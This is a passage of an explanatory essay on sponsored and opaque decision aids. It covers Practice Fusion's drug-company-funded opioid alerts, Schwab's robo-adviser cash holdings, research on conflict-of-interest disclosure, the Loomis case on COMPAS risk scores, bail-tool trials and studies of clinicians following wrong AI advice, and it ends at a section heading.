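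When talks began in 2013, the two companies discussed software that would check patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped that idea. By 2015 Pharma Co. X was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion proposed alerts aimed at patients who had never taken opioids or who took the immediate-release kind. It forecast that the alerts would bring Pharma Co. X 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Pharma Co. X's marketing department paid for the project under a $959,700 contract, which stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the company's products.

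The alerts went live in July 2016. One prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. Another suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. A third prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and listed nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids, with extended-release opioids mentioned in brackets. Pharma Co. X's marketing staff had asked for that mention. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in prescribing these drugs, approved it.

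The menu presented all the options equally. In March 2016 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release drugs if they did prescribe an opioid. People working on the alerts at both companies read this guidance and left it out. Nothing in the menu was false, and it named no sponsor or brand. Pharma Co. X had little need to include its brand name, because by its own account it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

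In the first five months, the alerts appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. By the time Practice Fusion turned them off in spring 2019, they had appeared about 230 million times. The company admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The admission doesn't include the size of the difference, some of which may exist because doctors who treat more pain would see more alerts and also prescribe more opioids.

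In December 2016, Practice Fusion's own analysis found that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share of any treatment it compared. Those patients may have started with worse pain, so this doesn't prove that the drugs were the worst treatment, but it was a reason to review the menu. A lawyer for Pharma Co. X had doubts about the program and considered pausing it. The material Practice Fusion then sent for legal review did not explain the program's commercial purpose, and the alerts continued.

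The company agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlements also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and an allegation that Practice Fusion had obtained certification for its software dishonestly. No court has ruled on those allegations, but the company admitted the facts about the pain alerts. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on conditions, including that an independent body approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it. The Department of Justice gave the company no credit for coming forward, because the company had not revealed the scheme even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about Pharma Co. X.

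### Schwab's cash

A robo-adviser is a program that recommends an investment portfolio based on a client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, then rebalances it as markets move. Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The program put part of each client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

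From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash its robo-adviser held for them and that the program would seek "optimal" returns. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) states that Schwab's internal analyses had shown that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash really depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay clients $187 million, including about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

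Charles Schwab defended the product in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022). Clients could choose to avoid an advisory fee by letting the firm hold some of their money in cash, and the firm said it did not hide that it earned revenue from its services. It added that hundreds of thousands of Americans had benefited.

An exchange like this can be fair, but a client has to know the price to judge it. Suppose a $100,000 portfolio earns 4.6% a year with Schwab's cash in it, and an equally risky portfolio without the extra cash earns 5%. The cash then costs the client $400 a year. A rival offering the second portfolio for a 0.3% fee would be the better choice at $300, but the client sees a fee of zero at Schwab and $300 at the rival.

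By 2022 Schwab was telling clients that the cash lowers returns "under certain market conditions", such as when riskier assets do better than cash. This is better than not telling them, but it still makes the lower returns sound like the normal result of investing cautiously. The SEC had found that clients would usually earn less without taking any less risk.

### When the errors lean one way

Most of the advice in both cases may have been sound. Asking patients about pain is good practice, and many of Schwab's clients may have done well. A user could therefore have checked the overall record, found it good, and still been misled by relying on it.

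In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half would do best on a certain drug. A doctor judges 80% of each half correctly. An AI system judges 85% of the whole group correctly, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. In the honest version, the system's 150 errors are split evenly between failing to recommend the drug to patients who need it and recommending it to patients who would do better without it. In the sponsored version, all 150 errors are of the second kind. The table shows how often each version is right when it disagrees with the doctor.

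| Disagreement | Honest system right | Sponsored system right |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends the drug, doctor would not prescribe it | 85 of 145 (59%) | 100 of 220 (45%) |
| System advises against the drug, doctor would prescribe it | 85 of 145 (59%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| All disagreements | 170 of 290 (59%) | 170 of 290 (59%) |

Both systems have the same overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row. A doctor who knows only that figure will defer to either system, and with the sponsored one she will prescribe the drug to 650 patients instead of 500. A doctor who knew that the sponsored system was biased toward the drug would accept its advice against the drug and use her own judgment whenever it recommended the drug. She would then be right in 87% of cases, two percentage points better than the system and seven better than she would be alone.

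To do this, she needs to know which way the errors lean and roughly how many there are. She can't easily learn this from experience, because a patient who gets an unnecessary painkiller may well report less pain. Asking a colleague won't help much either if the colleague uses the same software. When a system is unbiased, errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in the total amount of a drug prescribed, but the effect of a bias adds up across all the patients it affects.

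A client of a robo-adviser has even less information than the doctor for judging the advice. She usually has no portfolio of her own in mind to compare with the program's, and the cash lowers her return slightly each year but never makes a recommendation look wrong.

### What happens when advisers disclose

Practice Fusion would still have committed a crime if it had printed the sponsor's name on every alert, because the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids anyone to take money for recommending goods that federal health programmes pay for. The SEC's complaint against Schwab, by contrast, was about what the firm failed to tell its clients. American investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interest and to be open about conflicts. The Supreme Court found this duty in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a case about a firm that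 bought shares, recommended them to clients and sold them once the price rose. The duty falls on the firm whether a person or a program picks the investments.

A rule that permits conflicts of interest as long as the adviser discloses them assumes that the client will correct for the bias and that the adviser will not behave worse after disclosing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both assumptions and found that each could fail.

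Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down an estimate, earning more if it was accurate. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The other advisers earned more when it was high, and some of their estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion. All advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

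| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average gap between suggestion and private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

To reach the true average, an estimator had to subtract $2 from an adviser's suggestion when the adviser's conflict of interest was undisclosed, but $6 when it was disclosed. Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount biased advice as much as they should, even after disclosure.

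They suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Advisers may also expect the listener to discount the advice, and so inflate it to compensate.

Another experiment in the dissertation helps explain the listeners' behaviour. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and some that it was random. A last group read a vague notice that the figure's source "may have been trying" to influence them, modelled on the notices companies print (Cain gives one of Schwab's as an example). Students who saw high figures gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those of students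 who saw low ones, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in the advice yet make them feel more obliged to follow it, because they knew the adviser would lose something if they refused. A patient may also worry that turning down a treatment will look like an accusation. The pressure falls when people can decide without the adviser present.

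### Experiments with better results

Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice under certain conditions. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners learned how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value within a narrow range, so many of the biased suggestions were plain lies, and the next round's feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers who had given bad advice were always penalized if the listener started the process. In practice, a patient whose treatment fails rarely finds out whether bias or bad luck was to blame.

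Cain was defending his own earlier result, but his objection is a good one when applied to doctors. Most doctors with a conflict of interest believe in what they prescribe. The objection applies less well to Practice Fusion, whose employees forecast the extra sales in a spreadsheet. Disclosure might do more to restrain a company that knowingly slants its advice, if someone can check that advice afterwards. The doctors who saw the pain alerts had no way to check them.

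The adviser's profession may matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers thought the norm in their setting was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first, because disclosure reminded them of that norm. Among professional financial and medical advisers, it typically reduced bias. Cain and Banker reply that in some of these experiments the medical advisers were certain which option was better for the patient, so the results concern deliberate lying more than honest misjudgment. Professional norms also offer little protection when marketing staff make the decisions, as they largely did with the pain alerts.

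*Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments and concludes that disclosure generally fails when advisers are stuck with a conflict of interest but can help when they are able to avoid it. In the first experiment, 97 pairs of people played an online game in which the adviser helped the other player estimate the number of filled dots on a grid and earned more if the estimate was too high (Medical Xpress, 2014). Advisers who turn down money that would create a conflict can say so, which may win them customers.

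Practice Fusion could have charged doctors for its software, and Schwab could have charged clients a visible fee. If they had been obliged to state plainly what they earned by not doing so, they might have decided that the money was not worth the embarrassment. Competition could have a similar effect without a disclosure rule. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and report that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. However, bias can damage an adviser's reputation only if clients eventually notice it.

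Many of these studies also treat having a conflict of interest and giving biased advice as the same thing. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) point out this weakness in much earlier research. Some advisers with a conflict give good advice anyway, so a client who gives less weight to everything they recommend will wrongly reject some of it. Disclosure can therefore reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance at the same time.

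### Sponsored software

All of these experiments used human advisers, and the results may not fully apply to software. Doctors should feel less pressure to comply with software because they don't have to worry about offending it. Software also has no guilt about biased advice for a disclosure to ease, though the people who configure it may. Exaggeration could be a bigger problem, because a company that saw doctors ignoring its labelled alerts could rewrite them and measure the effect on prescriptions within weeks, which no adviser in the coin-jar experiment could do.

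Advertising in consumer chatbots and in the answer engines that clinicians use raises this problem again. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague by email that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", and contrasted this with a marketing programme that displayed a banner. Readers can discount a labelled banner, but when a payment changes the answer itself, they have no unsponsored answer to compare it with.

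A company that sells adverts next to an LLM's answers can promise that advertisers don't influence those answers, but users can't confirm this from the answers they receive. Suppose a model recommends a certain drug in 30% of suitable cases, and in 36% once the manufacturer becomes an advertiser. A tester would need about a thousand answers from before the deal and a thousand from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. A doctor who asks about one patient sees only a single reasonable recommendation. The influence could also lead the model to mention a side effect last or omit a cheaper alternative, and counting recommendations would not detect either change.

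Software is easier to police than people in one respect, because an auditor with access to the system can run the same cases with and without the sponsor's changes. No one can run that comparison on a doctor who has had lunch with a sales representative. The independent body that reviews Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts could run it before any doctor sees the alerts.

The comparison might also help users directly. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it beside unbiased advice. A medical answer engine could show both versions, although a sponsor would have little reason to pay for that. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. For the pain alerts, this would have meant giving the drug company's marketing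 staff no say in the menu.

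## State v. Loomis: a sentence informed by a secret risk score

A Wisconsin judge cited a risk score when he sent Eric Loomis to prison, and the company that developed the scoring software kept secret how it calculated the score. The software, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment.

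COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview. Its risk report shows three bars, each from 1 to 10, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, though its user guide explains that criminal history has the most weight. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a simple weighted sum, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

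*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision, sets out the facts. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them. The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three risk measures. The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

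The prosecutor still asked Horne to use the scores in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. When Loomis later asked for a new sentence, Horne said he would have imposed exactly the same one without the score.

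### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis argued that using the score violated his constitutional right to due process. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. They also have a right to an individualized sentence, but COMPAS describes groups. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

Loomis based his objection to secrecy on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used part of a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, so he could check the answers it contained and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. As for the use of group data, the court thought a score would raise constitutional problems if it determined the sentence,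 but could help a judge who weighed it with everything else. The court also accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. It added that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex. In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence without a dissent.

The court's answer on secrecy is its weakest. Loomis and Horne had the same report, but neither knew how Northpointe had produced the scores. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that Horne didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but her colleagues had refused it.

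The two sides' lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it might count being male as a risk factor. The state said it compared each offender with others of the same sex. If the state was right, a woman who scores 9 is high-risk compared with other women, and because women reoffend less than men, she is probably less likely to reoffend than a man who scores 9. If sex is instead one factor in a scale shared by men and women, the two should be about equally likely to reoffend. A judge who doesn't know which account is right can't properly compare a man's score with a woman's.

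### What Loomis could check

The report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's past, including 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check each answer against the public record and see his three scores, but he could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, who was in the comparison group, or how often COMPAS was wrong about people like him.

Loomis could correct a wrong answer but couldn't show how it had affected his score. If a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, the mistake might have moved his score from 4 to 9 or left it unchanged. Northpointe could have shown the effect by rerunning the program with the corrected answer, without revealing any weights. Rerunning it with only his sex changed would have shown how much, if at all, sex affected his score.

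### Considering a score without relying on it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A score may help to divert a low-risk offender from prison or to set conditions of probation, such as drug tests and electronic monitoring.

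These limits are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score that influences the first decision also influences the second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. But there is little point in showing a judge the score unless it can sometimes change the sentence, and if it can, then in some borderline case it will make the difference between probation and prison. Requiring independent reasons won't prevent this, because a borderline case has good reasons on both sides.

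Horne said the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime. But COMPAS bases its scores largely on an offender's record, so the score partly repeated evidence Horne had already considered. It should have added less to his confidence than an independent opinion would have.

### What a judge could do with the warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required every background report with a COMPAS score to state these limits and give five further warnings:

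- Northpointe has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
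- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

None of the warnings includes a number, so a judge can't tell from them how far to discount a score. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published figures for Broward County, Florida, in an analysis of COMPAS scores that the court cited and Northpointe disputed. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, compared with 61% of those whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk, so such a rating was informative but far from proof that a defendant would be arrested again.

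The lack of a Wisconsin study could change a judge's confidence the most. In Broward County, Florida, about 63% of the people who were arrested again had medium or high scores, as did 32% of those who were not. Suppose COMPAS separates the two groups equally well in Wisconsin, but only a fifth of offenders there are arrested again. Out of 1,000 offenders, 126 of the 200 who are arrested again would have medium or high scores, as would 256 of the other 800. An offender with such a score would then have a 33% chance (126 in 382) of another arrest, compared with 61% in Broward County. If more offenders are arrested again in Wisconsin than in Broward County, the chance would be higher than 61%. A judge can't tell from the warning which is the case.

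The warning about group data should change much less. Every statistical prediction about a person is based on data about other people, and if 61% of those with a certain score reoffend, 61% is a reasonable estimate for one of them until the judge learns something more specific. The warning might help a judge who mistakes a score of 9 out of 10 for a 90% chance of reoffending, but stating the actual percentage would help more. The warning is also a reminder to look for facts the score leaves out. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of such facts.

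The warning about minority offenders could mislead a judge who wants to act on it. ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. This difference might lead a judge to discount a black defendant's high score, even though medium and high scores were about equally reliable for both groups, with 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received them arrested again. Both findings can be true because a larger share of black defendants were arrested again overall (51% against 39%). The unequal error rates are a serious objection to using the tool at all, but they give a judge little reason to trust one defendant's score less than another's. A possible reason to do so is that arrests also depend on whom the police choose to stop, and neither COMPAS nor ProPublica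 had data on crimes that led to no arrest.

Secrecy by itself gives a judge no reason to think the true risk is higher or lower than the score. The warning that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing affects which questions the score is relevant to. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending wouldn't show how much punishment Loomis deserved, so a judge should give it no weight on that question.

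Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they consider. This would expose a judge who had ignored the warnings, but a judge without local error rates could still do little more than repeat those warnings.

### Would validation have been enough?

Durán and Jongsma hold that a good track record can justify relying on an opaque system. On that view, Loomis did not need to see COMPAS's weights if studies had shown that it was reliable. The studies available to the court were mixed. One in New York found the recidivism scale 71% accurate. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A follow-up in 2010 found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not.

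That standard refers to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. A judge can't tell from an AUC what percentage of people with a score of 9 reoffend. That requires a calibration check, which very few of the studies report.

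With good local figures, a judge could decide how much weight a typical score deserves without knowing the formula. Such figures would improve accuracy more than disclosing the weights, which few judges could evaluate. But the judge still couldn't detect the wrongly typed arrest or see how much of the score merely repeats the criminal record. The figures also can't settle whether a factor is a fair basis for punishment. The corrections department explained that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early and had failed on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. Unemployment may well predict crime, but a defendant could reasonably object to going to prison partly because he was out of work, and he can only make that objection if he knows that unemployment counted.

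Northpointe has a commercial reason to keep its formula from competitors, but the secrecy doesn't seem to make COMPAS much more accurate. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that many American courts use when deciding on bail, uses age and eight facts about criminal history, and its printout shows the value of each. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

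### What judges do with risk scores

The best evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from bail decisions, made soon after arrest. Two trials tested the PSA by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge saw it. The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Each area applies its own rules to turn these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

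*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The table, calculated from the papers' counts and percentages, shows how often judges departed from the PSA's recommendation. For cases where judges didn't see the recommendation, the researchers compared the decision with what the PSA would have recommended.

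| Place and recommendation | Judge departed, PSA not shown | Judge departed, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, no cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Dane County, all cases | 30% | 24% |
| Utah, no cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, cash bail | 15% | 16% |
| Utah, all cases | 58% | 52% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it about six percentage points more often in both Dane County and Utah. They still departed from it in a quarter of cases in Dane County and half in Utah. When they did, they were usually more lenient than the PSA in Dane County and much harsher in Utah, so the tool pushed decisions toward harshness in Dane County and leniency in Utah.

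It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved because, as with Watson's treatments, nobody sees the result of the option not chosen. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to solve this. If each group had 1,000 cases, random assignment would make the groups similar, so about the same number of defendants in each would behave well if released without cash bail. If judges who saw the PSA released 20 more of these people, they must have imposed needless cash bail on about 20 fewer. Mistaken releases can be counted directly.

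By this method, showing judges the PSA did not significantly change their error rate in Dane County. Following the PSA in every case would not have been an improvement either, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. For violent crime, the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges' alone.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In bail decisions in one American city, they found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The two studies covered different courts and used different methods, so they needn't conflict. Together they suggest that no general rule, whether to follow the score or to trust the judge, would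 be right for every court. A court would have to measure its own judges' overrides to know which rule works better there.

Judges also respond to the recommendation itself, not only to the predicted risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves had not changed. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, who may fear blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime.

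Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. A judge who wants protection from criticism could use a COMPAS score the same way, and this would be hard to detect if the judge also gave the independent reasons the Wisconsin court requires.

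The Utah trial raises another problem that also applies to COMPAS. A risk score predicts what will happen if a defendant is released, but a judge needs to know what difference bail or prison would make. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of committing a crime if released. They get the same score, even though cash bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's at 40%. Bail can even increase the risk, and the American Bar Association has warned that locking up low-risk offenders with more dangerous ones may do the same.

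Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would estimate outcomes under each possible decision, though they have not built one. When they applied this approach to the Utah data, whether judges made better decisions with the PSA depended on how much harm cash bail itself was assumed to do. A court that adopts a score has to make the same assumption. The greater the assumed harm, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better, mainly because judges who saw it required cash bail less often.

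### Secrecy and the right to object since 2016

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. By contrast, a 2019 Idaho statute on pretrial risk tools entitles a defendant to review the data and calculations behind his own score, and developers can't refuse by claiming a trade secret.

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court considered that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under a similar procedure, a Wisconsin judge could have had an expert examine COMPAS in private and report on the points Loomis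 disputed.

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary's rules committee published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would not help a defendant in Loomis's position, because the federal rules of evidence, like Wisconsin's, do not apply at sentencing. For the same reason, the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence at a trial.

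## Explanations shown to clinicians: three experiments on wrong advice

COMPAS gave judges a score without reasons. Developers of medical software often supply reasons for its answers, hoping that these will help doctors notice when an answer is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees such software, has called on developers to make the software's logic open to review. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by showing clinicians advice that the researchers knew was partly wrong.

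An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone notice an error. For yes/no questions, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right, $f$ the share of right advice that doctors follow, and $r$ the share of wrong advice that they reject. Their accuracy is then

$$a f + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and doctors follow 70% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong. They are right in 66% of cases. Now suppose an explanation makes them ten percentage points more likely to follow any advice. They follow 80% of the right advice but reject only 40% of the wrong, and their accuracy rises to 72%. They catch fewer errors, but their accuracy still rises because most of the advice is right. If only 40% of the advice were right, the same change would lower their accuracy from 58% to 56%. An explanation works as a safeguard only if doctors reject more of the wrong advice,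 and a rise in accuracy doesn't show that they do.

### Heat maps and biased models

In a 2023 study in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Heat maps colour the regions of a scan that most influenced the model's output. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, their judgements were correct about 73% of the time.

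In six of the cases, the clinicians also saw a model's ratings of the three diseases. Three of these cases used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as the low bone density common in old people.

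The accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may not have affected this loss of accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI.

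To benefit from one of these heat maps, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and conclude that the model was probably responding to age. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Holm discusses critics of heat maps who raise the same worry.

The experiment used short written cases and extreme biases, so it doesn't show how much harm a typical hospital model does. But the extreme biases should have made it easier for clinicians to spot the problem from the heat maps, because the highlighted regions were plainly irrelevant.

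### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists can also follow wrong advice in a task they perform every day. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

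| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean needless further tests. An illustration in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that their screen included a heat map, a visual explanation that they could switch off. The researchers did not compare readings with and without the heat map, so it may have made these mistakes more or less likely.

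In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but thinks its figures cannot be applied to ordinary screening. The AI was simulated, nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with a real system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Automation bias may well have affected some of those readings too, but the system helped radiologists more often than it misled them.

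Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice on mammograms, but it seemed to protect them completely in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the number of ratings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so the last result could reflect a few unusually good radiologists.

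A system can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. An explanation attached to each finding could not have helped, because the AI had not marked these cancers.

In another experiment he discusses, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

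### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

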